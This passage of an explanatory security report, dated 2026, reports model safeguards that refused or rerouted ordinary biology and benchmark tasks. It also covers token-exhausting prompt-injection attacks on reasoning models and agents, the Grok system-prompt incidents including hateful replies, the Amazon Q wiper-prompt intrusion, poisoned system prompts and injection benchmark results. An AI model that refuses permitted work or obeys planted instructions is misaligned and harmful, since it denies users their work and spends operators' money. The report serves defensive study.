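The average combines kinds of work with very different rates. At launch, the safeguard sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have triggered it far more often than a novelist. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened with every task.

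Anthropic suspended access to the model soon after launch and restored it on 1 July with an additional classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak that led to the US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) notes that it may also produce more false positives.

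Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them measures the effect of the safeguards more directly. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

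## Inputs that make a system slow and expensive

Some inputs let the system answer correctly but make the answer much slower or more expensive to produce. If someone used such inputs against the kitchen shop's assistant, customers would get slow replies and the shop would get a large bill, but an accuracy test might not reveal a problem.

### Why reasoning and tool calls set the cost

A reasoning model produces its working one token at a time, like its answer, so more reasoning means a longer wait and more computing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

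C ≈ κ(L_in + L_reason + L_out),

where the three lengths are the numbers of tokens in the input, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the cost of processing one token. On hard questions the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer. The formula is a simplification, because suppliers generally charge more for output than for input, and reasoning counts as output.

Who pays for the extra tokens depends on the contract. A business that buys access by the token pays for them, while a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays a flat fee, so OpenAI bears the cost of a long reply.

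Agents have a second source of cost. After each tool call, the software normally sends the model the whole history again, including everything that earlier tools returned. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N model calls as

N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T,

where P is the length of the starting prompt and T is the length of each tool result. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 1,000, four calls use 14,000 tokens of input and forty use 860,000. Ten times as many calls therefore need about 61 times as much input. Lower prices for text that the supplier has recently processed can soften this.

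The text a model reads affects how long it reasons and how many tools it calls, so an attacker can increase both by planting text that contains extra work. The answer may be no worse, because the model can finish the extra work and then return to the user's question. Users rarely notice, since many products hide the reasoning.

### Planted text that lengthens reasoning

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, a code repository or a skill file (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job). The attacker plants text there that gives the model an unrelated problem to work on, without changing the user's question or the model.

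The tests covered nine reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Reasoning grew by a factor of 13 to 46 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and by a factor of 3 to 13 on FreshQA, which asks for facts from web pages. On MuSR, a set of puzzles based on long stories, the change ranged from almost none to a twelvefold increase.

The figure of 46 comes from o1. The table shows its average reasoning tokens on all five tasks, three of which belong to MuSR.

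| Task | Normal | With planted text | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| Placing objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| Allocating teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |

The planted text added between 6,300 and 7,300 tokens on every task. The multiple is large on SQuAD mainly because o1 normally does little reasoning on those questions, so a multiple alone is a poor measure of the extra cost.

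Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. On FreshQA, it changed by between −4 and +5 percentage points and fell by one point on average. The largest drop on any task was 14 points, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries, but that task had only 50 questions, so chance could explain much of the drop.

Results are mixed on whether newer models are more vulnerable, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that they are. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, and the planted text raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. On SQuAD, however, GPT-5 used 2,940 tokens under attack, compared with 4,900 for o3-mini. The attack still worked on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which used 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

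Coding agents varied more. In the worst case for each, reasoning rose from 722 tokens to 9,175 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 (12.7 times), from 186 to 795 in Codex (4.3 times) and from 225 to 622 in Claude Code (2.8 times). All the finished programs passed their tests. The reasoning figure for Claude Code understates the damage, because its output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. *OTora*, a 2026 framework for testing agents, had similar effects on agents that shop, handle email and operate a computer. It increased reasoning tokens by up to ten times and caused comparable delays, while accuracy stayed nearly normal.

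### Subscribers who ask expensive questions

The attacker in *ReasoningBomb* has an ordinary subscription and controls only their own messages. They send short prompts that take the model a long time to answer, which harms the company that runs the model and the other customers who have to wait. The answers don't have to be right, since only the attacker reads them.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. With their most effective setting, replies averaged 18,759 tokens including the reasoning, six to seven times the average for two sets of ordinary questions. Averages for individual models ranged from about 2,700 tokens for Kimi K2, which doesn't reason before answering, to 30,900 for MiniMax-M2, with GPT-5 at about 6,800.

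The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 286.7, which is the ratio of the reply's length to the prompt's length. It shows how short a prompt the attacker can send to get a long reply, not how much the attack adds to a normal bill. Ordinary problems from a mathematics competition had a ratio of about 97.

Those competition problems took 11,926 tokens on average, so the attack prompts took only 57% more than hard questions that a student might ask. This makes the attack difficult to block. Combined filters on the prompt and the start of the reply flagged 1.6% of the attack prompts and 1.1% of the competition problems.

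Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handles one request at a time. When attacks made up 10% of requests and replies could run to 32,000 tokens, the attacks took 64% of the computing time, and the server completed 4.3 ordinary requests a minute instead of 8.5. Limiting replies to 4,000 tokens reduced that share to 27%, but the answers to many of the competition problems would not fit within that limit. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect on a typical service, because all the ordinary requests were short factual questions.

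### Tools that keep an agent busy

A limit on the length of each reply does not limit how many replies an agent produces. An attacker who controls a server that supplies one of the agent's tools can exploit this. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made such a server return the correct result only after a long series of calls. They tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Large, on 464 requests.

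The models produced an average of between 87 and 1,298 tokens per request normally, and between 57,255 and 90,298 under attack. Output grew most for Mistral Large, which had the lowest normal figure, rising 658 times to 57,255 tokens. It grew least for Seed-32B, at about 66 times, although that model produced more tokens under attack (85,037) than Mistral Large did. These multiples are for output tokens, not money. Energy use rose by roughly 100 to 560 times, and other work on the same machine ran at about half its usual speed.

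The attack made answers somewhat less accurate. Averaged over the models and two benchmarks, 93% of tasks succeeded without the attack, while 84% both ran long and ended correctly under it. The share of correct answers therefore fell by at most nine points on average, though it could have fallen by as much as 19 for one model. Zhou and colleagues ran all the tests in a simulator with prepared tool results, so a real product might behave differently.

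The attack in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) requires less of the attacker, who only has to get some extra tools listed beside the legitimate ones. Lee, Jang and colleagues added 14 tools that led agents into loops. A general-purpose agent with 100 normal tools used up to 14.6 times its usual tokens. In Qwen-Code, a coding agent with 44 normal tools, token use ranged from 5.5 times the usual amount with DeepSeek V3.2 to 142.4 times with MiniMax-M2.

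With MiniMax-M2, each problem took 6.5 million tokens instead of 45,900, and 38 minutes instead of 82 seconds. These token totals include the history the model rereads at every step, so they aren't comparable with the output counts in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The Qwen-Code test used only seven problems.

This attack was easier to notice because it often made the system fail at its task. On GPQA Diamond, the set of very hard science questions, five of six models lost less than eight points, but DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 70% to 27%. On an older programming test, three models fell from between 30% and 41% to below 10%. Their scores without the attack were already low for that test, so the general-purpose agent was probably hampering them too. In Qwen-Code, some runs used up their whole budget and produced nothing.

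Zhang and colleagues measured the cost in dollars. In their tests, the attacker controlled what an already approved tool returned. At list prices, 69 attack sessions had a median cost of $0.72 and a maximum of $3.40, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. But the ordinary sessions involved a different task. Among sessions of exactly four turns, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%. Most of the expense seems to come from making the agent take more turns, which an operator can limit.

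### A spending limit at work

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on GPT-5, for which Kumar and colleagues give a price of $10 per million output tokens. Someone plants text in a product listing, and it works as well as it did on SQuAD, where GPT-5's reasoning rose about 20 times, from 150 tokens to 2,940. The reasoning for one question now costs 2.94 cents instead of 0.15. If 10,000 questions a month bring up the listing, the shop pays $294 for reasoning instead of $15. (Its total bill rises by less than 20 times, because it also pays for input.)

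The table shows what a limit on reasoning costs would do, assuming that every affected question needs the average amount.

| Limit per question | Monthly cost | What customers get |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 4 cents | $294 | A correct answer, but slowly |
| 2 cents (2,000 tokens) | $200 | No answer |
| 1 cent (1,000 tokens) | $100 | No answer |

The two lower limits save money, but an attack then leaves the task unfinished, which for the customer is much like a refusal. Even with the 1-cent limit, the shop pays nearly seven times the normal amount for a task that isn't completed. That limit would also interrupt legitimate requests, since GPT-5 used more than 1,000 reasoning tokens on average for two of the MuSR tasks without any attack.

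In this example, the shop might do best to set the limit at 4 cents and pay the extra $279 until someone finds the planted text. The choice is different for an agent that can spend several dollars on one task.

### What the defences achieve

Limits on tokens and tool calls cap the loss, but Zhou and colleagues found that their attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed. With most models, the attack usually still ended in a correct answer, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can operate just below the limit. The limit also has to be low enough to be effective, since the 1,000 turns per session that Lee and colleagues allowed did little to contain the loops.

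*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of strict limits. Its system divides a task into steps and gives each step a token budget based on ordinary runs. It also limits time and the size of tool results, and keeps a reserve for resuming interrupted steps. When not under attack, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of its tasks whether or not it used the system. The table shows the results under the heaviest version of each attack.

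| Attack | Tokens per task, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Very large tool results | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 3 points fewer with the system |
| Extra text that stays in the history | 274,700 and 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| False error messages | 218,300 and 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The system worked best against the attack that inflated token use the most. Against extra text in the history, it cut token use by 22.5% but left many more tasks unfinished. It also needs an operator who can list a task's steps in advance and check in the company's records that each one is done, so it suits refunds and flight changes better than open-ended research.

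Trimming the history is another option. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool results on tasks that depended on them. With two model suppliers, only 2 of 12 tasks succeeded when the old results were deleted. When the results were replaced with short summaries of the facts, 10 tasks succeeded with one supplier and 11 with the other. On a second set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 30% more than using summaries.

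Safety filters help little because they look for harmful content, and text that makes a model do extra work need not contain any. Three filters that Kumar and colleagues tried, including Llama Guard, flagged none of the planted text. Rewriting retrieved text before the model read it removed most of the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 50%, compared with 60% on clean text. The monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested caught less than 3% of their attacks. Lee and colleagues tried suppressing words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another round of reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 still used 15 times its normal number of tokens on a mathematics test, because the loops added calls and did not rely on making each call longer.

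Vetting third-party tools should keep out the crudest attacks, though none of these studies measured how well it works. Approval at installation isn't enough, since an attacker may later take over an approved service and change only what it returns. The server in *Beyond Max Tokens* would also have passed a check for correct results. An operator would need to keep monitoring how many calls and tokens each tool normally causes. Few tools have their own safeguards. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for tool servers and related software and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost.

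### Tests on live services

The evidence comes from researchers' own tests of models and agents, and none of these studies documents a malicious attack of this kind on a live service. Kumar and colleagues sent their inputs to commercial models, but on a small scale. Liu and colleagues did the same, and only simulated the effect on other customers. Lee and colleagues avoided commercial services because testing them might break the terms of use.

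Zhang and colleagues describe two tests by other researchers. In *Clawdrain*, a tampered skill made an agent built on OpenClaw use six to seven times its normal number of tokens. The test ran through a real commercial interface, in a set-up resembling a live product. *ThinkTrap* drew very long replies from commercial models, but its researchers showed a slowdown for other users only on a server they ran themselves.

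Malicious tools have reached real users. Lee and colleagues cite tampered packages on npm, a public software library, but do not report that these ran up anyone's bill. Attackers may also prefer theft, since they usually gain nothing directly from a victim's spending. But the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an operator who sees correct answers and a higher bill could easily attribute the increase to heavier use.

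## Changes to the operator's own instructions: Grok and Amazon Q

One changed line in the operator's instructions can affect every user at once, whereas a planted document affects only the requests that bring it into the context. In 2025, such changes led to three public incidents with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. That July, an outsider got a destructive instruction into a released version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. These are the real cases closest to the prompt engineering error that de Caro hopes to cause in Chinese military AI, though none of the published accounts links them to a foreign state.

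The incidents had different causes, so different measures would have prevented them. A harmful change can come from a saboteur, from an employee who skips the approval process, perhaps with good intentions, or from an operator who follows the rules but doesn't know what the new instructions will do.

### Grok in February 2025

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within a week, an X user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, the list included a rule to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The rule did not fully control the model. VentureBeat reports that a user who posted screenshots of it also got Grok to criticise both men.

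A model can make up a plausible list of instructions, so a printout like this is only a clue. In this case, xAI confirmed the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, said that an employee had changed the prompt because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The line was in Grok 3's prompt for at most about a week.

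On this account, the change was unauthorised but not sabotage. But the account comes only from xAI, and a company has an obvious reason to blame one new employee for a rule that protects its owner. The effect was narrow. Most people never asked Grok about misinformation, and a general accuracy test would probably have missed it.

### Grok in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement carried by IT-Online. For several hours, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the claims appeared in replies to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says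 the change stood out more because Grok had often contradicted Musk's political opinions before.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got round it. Neowin (2025) notes that the company did not disclose who was responsible. Without knowing the person or the motive, outsiders can't tell whether this was sabotage, a political intervention or a clumsy attempt to correct Grok's answers on one topic. If the aim was to influence people who asked about South Africa, the change defeated itself, because the irrelevant replies exposed it within hours.

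xAI promised three measures afterwards. It would publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, and add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, it would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Grok also drew criticism for replies that questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change had caused them.

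### Grok in July 2025

The July incident is harder to explain, because xAI changed Grok's instructions at least twice within a few days. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an update that xAI made to the published prompt over the 4 July weekend. The new text told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

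On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these replies were unprovoked. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. eWeek reports that Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation over alleged insults to President Erdoğan and others, and that a court restricted access to Grok's content in Turkey.

Outsiders suspected the change they could see, the line about media bias. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) connected users' complaints to that line on the morning of 8 July. But according to xAI's later explanation, another set of instructions had by then been live for almost nine hours.

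Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes that explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that feeds into the Grok account. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer intended to use. They stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, staff ran ablations, tests in which one removes parts of the prompt and sees whether the behaviour changes. They blamed three instructions, which told Grok:

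- to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct
- to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to repeat the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The second line would look harmless to most reviewers. A kitchen shop might tell its assistant to match the customer's tone, and the problem would go unnoticed until an angry customer wrote in. The effect depends on the text the instruction is applied to, so a reviewer can't judge it by reading the prompt alone.

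By xAI's account, this was operator error and nobody attacked the prompt, although X users could then steer Grok with their posts. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt.

Some people doubted that a prompt could explain what Grok did. The independent researcher Simon Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small prompt change doesn't push other models into Nazism. Musk partly agreed, writing on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, 2025).

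The two explanations are compatible. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the bad replies began within hours of the update. But the model determines how much damage a bad line in the prompt can do, and restoring the old prompt leaves the model unchanged. Later problems fit this view. By 15 July, xAI had found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" joke. When users asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI addressed both problems by adding more lines to the prompt (Willison, 2025).

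Willison also found that the line about political correctness, which xAI blamed for the July posts, appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. So xAI had not published all the instructions given to Grok, despite its promise in May. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

### Amazon Q Developer

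Amazon Q Developer is available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, develops the extension in a public repository, where outsiders can propose changes. The person who claimed responsibility for the attack told 404 Media that they submitted a proposal on 13 July 2025 and ended up with administrator credentials. They then added code containing an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS released the code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

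AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with more permissions than it needed. The token was in the configuration of CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically builds and tests software. A separate AWS bulletin (2025) explains that a proposed change could expose such a token if CodeBuild ran the change automatically. The token let the intruder write directly to the repository, and the release process included the new code without anyone stopping it.

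The Amazon Q case differs slightly from the Grok cases because the intruder added a program that was supposed to send the assistant a new command, rather than editing its standing instructions. The result for the user would have been much the same, since the command came with the operator's own software and would have run on every computer with that version.

According to NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the official entry for the flaw, the code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error prevented it from successfully calling the Q command-line tool. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, a report from a cloud security company, likewise describes code that executed on users' machines and then failed. AWS's statement that the code was "unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error" is therefore a little misleading if taken literally. AWS also says the code changed nothing in any customer's system.

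Because of this error, the incident provides no evidence about whether the model would have obeyed. It might have refused, or the tool might have asked the user for permission first. The intruder claimed that they broke the code on purpose, as a warning, and wanted to see whether AWS would admit the problem. That may be true, but an accidental mistake would have left the same error. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder also claimed that they could have done much more damage with their access. This seems plausible, since someone who can add code to a release doesn't need a language model to delete files.

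The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since it first became available, but fewer people probably received version 1.84.0. Amazon rated the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10.

AWS learned of the code from security researchers. It replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0, withdrew 1.84.0 and told users to delete any remaining copies of the withdrawn version. Its first public notice came on the evening of 23 July, hours after the 404 Media article and six days after the release of 1.84.0. In that notice, AWS said only that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved change. By 25 July, AWS had acknowledged in the bulletin that it had distributed malicious code. McLaughlin concluded in The Information that if the intruder was testing whether AWS would admit what had happened, the company had failed.

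AWS also strengthened CodeBuild and advised its customers not to automatically build proposals from untrusted contributors. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz found that the first repair had left one process from which they could still obtain credentials. They also found faulty lists of trusted contributors in four other AWS repositories, including that of a widely used software library. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) states that the company corrected the lists within 48 hours, checked all its other public repositories and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

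### Altered system prompts in experiments

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) altered the system prompts of several models under controlled conditions and measured the effect on accuracy in tasks such as mathematics and coding. The effect persisted through 500 turns of conversation, as one would expect, since the system prompt is part of every request.

The experiments also tested a reminder as a defence, and it failed. Training on the instruction hierarchy is unlikely to help either, because the better a model has learned to put the operator's text first, the more faithfully it should follow a poisoned version of it. The experiments assume that the attacker can already edit the system prompt, so they measure the possible damage and not how hard it is to gain that access.

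An attacker may be able to supply an operator's instructions without a stolen password, because some operators download ready-made system prompts from public marketplaces. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2026) used an automated search to write malicious system prompts that let a model answer most questions normally but make it give wrong or biased answers to a chosen few, such as whom to vote for. The search needed only the models' replies, not their parameters. They tested the prompts on open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5.

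On the chosen questions, the models' F1 score fell by up to 70%, while their general abilities barely changed. F1 combines two measures,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and R (recall) is the share of the true positives that it finds. The figure of 70% is the best result and not an average, and both commercial models were already old by 2026. Perplexity filters, which Shafran and colleagues found effective against some planted documents, did not detect these prompts. Pham and Le explain that real system prompts contain a good deal of untidy text anyway.

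The prompts in this study resemble the February change to Grok more than the changes in May and July. People noticed those later changes within a day because Grok's replies were irrelevant or hateful. A change that affects only a few questions could last much longer, especially if users can't get the product to print its instructions.

### Treating a prompt as software

Operators can manage changes to their prompts the way programmers manage changes to code. A version-control system records who changed what and when, and lets them restore any earlier version. A second person reviews each change, and automatic tests run before it goes live. Some operators also publish their prompts. The table estimates which of these safeguards would have caught each change.

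| Change | Review by a second person | Publication | Tests with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February | Probably | Yes, if someone read the prompt | Only with a question on that topic |
| Grok, May | No, someone got round it | Only if automatic | Yes, with almost any set of questions |
| Grok, July | Only if the reviewer saw the complete prompt | No, the public copy was incomplete | Only with hostile posts in the test |
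| Amazon Q | Yes, if no account could skip it | Not in time | No, unless the test watched what the program tried to run |

Review works only if nobody can avoid it. A rule that employees must ask a colleague would not have stopped the person who changed Grok's prompt in May. The software that puts prompts into service has to reject any change that a second person has not approved, including changes from automated accounts. At AWS, the intruder used a build system's token, so a rule that covered only human staff would have missed the change. A reviewer who compared versions 1.83 and 1.84.0 would almost certainly have noticed an instruction in plain English to delete everything.

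In the July update to Grok, the harmful lines came in through a change to code, so someone who reviewed only the prompt file would not have seen them. The operator can catch such changes by checking the text that reaches the model. A program can compute a short fingerprint of the approved prompt, called a hash, and compare it with the hash of the live one. Any difference, even a comma, produces a different hash. The program must first remove the parts that are supposed to vary, such as the user's name, handle and location, which appeared at the start of Grok's system prompt in 2024.

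A version history makes a bad change easier to undo and investigate, though it doesn't prevent one. With a complete record, an operator can compare the time of the first strange reply with the list of recent edits instead of testing the prompt line by line. AWS similarly recommends checking repository logs for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials. An intruder with enough access could also alter the history, so it is safer to keep a copy where the people and programs that edit prompts can't change it.

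When an operator publishes its prompts, outsiders can find problems it missed. In February, users found the line about Musk and Trump because Grok would show its prompt, and Babuschkin said that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do. But publication does little if nobody reads the text in time. The repository for Amazon Q was public, and the destructive instruction still reached a release. Publication may also help attackers, who can look for weaknesses in the exact wording, though that risk is probably small for a product like Grok, whose users could extract the prompt anyway.

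### What a test after each change can detect

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. To test a prompt, the operator asks the same questions before and after a change and compares the answers. Suppose the kitchen shop's assistant gets 184 of 200 test questions right, and the staff then rewrite its system prompt. The new version gets 181 right, because 8 right answers became wrong and 5 wrong answers became right. If the rewrite made no real difference, each of these 13 changes would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and at least 8 would be for the worse about 29% of the time, so the staff have little reason to worry. If 14 answers had become wrong and only 2 had become right, the chance of a result at least that bad would be about 0.2%, and the staff should restore the old prompt.

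Such a test will miss a change that affects only rare questions. If the change spoils a share s of all questions, the chance that a random set of n questions contains at least one spoilt question is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of questions spoilt | Chance that 200 test questions include one |
|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 18% |

If a change affects one question in a thousand, the staff would need about 3,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of including one that it spoils. They can test much more efficiently by choosing questions on subjects that somebody might want to tamper with. For the shop, these include refunds, product safety and competitors' products. For Grok, they would have included its owner, other politicians and current conflicts. However, an attacker may choose a subject nobody thought of, as Pham and Le's prompts illustrate. A wrong answer to one of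 200 questions is also easy to dismiss as chance, so the staff can repeat that question 20 times with each version of the prompt to see whether the difference persists.

The test must also check more than whether answers are correct. In May, Grok could have answered a question about sport correctly and then added a paragraph about South Africa. A simple check for political subjects in replies to non-political questions would have caught this. To catch the July problem, the test would have needed to include threads that already contained hateful posts, because the instructions did most of their harm when Grok copied the tone of a thread.

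Tests that run only after an approved change won't catch an unapproved one, so an operator should also run a short version against the live product, perhaps every hour, from a system that the people who edit the prompt don't control. An hourly test that included unrelated questions would probably have caught the May change before most of America woke up. It would not have caught the Amazon Q code, which left the assistant's answers unchanged. To catch that code, AWS would have had to start each new release on an isolated computer and record which programs it tried to run.

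If the planted command had worked, the users' last protection would have been the limits on what the assistant could do without their permission. If a coding assistant needs approval to delete files or cloud resources, the user has a chance to stop such a command, wherever it came from.

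## Measured resistance to prompt injection for control

The command planted in Amazon Q failed for technical reasons, so nobody learned whether the model would have followed it. AI companies and security firms now test this directly by planting instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent has to read, then counting how often the agent does something harmful that its user never asked for. The best current models resist most of these attacks, but the success rate of attacks varies a great deal with the task, the attacker's skill and persistence, and the safeguards around the model.

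### The newest models

*FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, is the most recent comparison and covers models released as late as November 2026. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission. The results below use k = 5, which presumably means five attempts per test case.

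| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Chance could explain the order of GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, but probably not the gap between them and Gemini 4 Carbon. The ranking has no separate entries for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, so Mythos 5.2 would probably score much like Fable 5.2, unless Fable's stronger cybersecurity safeguards stopped some of the attacks.

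Newer models are not always more resistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than Kimi K3, which had an attack success rate of 31.4%, while the rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. Such large differences between neighbouring versions suggest that resistance depends on whether the developer trained for it, and doesn't simply come with general ability.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

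The best-documented test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, explains how it works. Competition participants looked for attacks on leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. An attack had to cause an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

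The main result is the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to work than 15 on Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and reached the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the conditions didn't favour Claude. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, since participants in the competition had attacked that model directly.

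OpenAI later used a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks from competitions held up to April 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on had a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% on this version and 20.0% on the smaller one, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Scaling Astra's rate by the same proportion as Sol's gives roughly 6% on the smaller set, but this is only a rough guess because the added attacks may affect the two models differently.

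Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On the Gray Swan benchmark, it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate among the models Anthropic compared, according to *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the launch.

The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 did less well on that benchmark than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. But when users themselves asked for something harmful on a computer, Haiku refused more often than either larger model. Resisting a stranger's planted instructions and refusing a malicious user are evidently separate skills, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to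 its score on the other.

### The same model in different settings

Anthropic also tested its models in three settings against attackers who had worked to improve their attacks. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each coding and computer-use scenario. Professional human testers wrote the attacks for the browser scenarios, with ten attempts allowed per scenario. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

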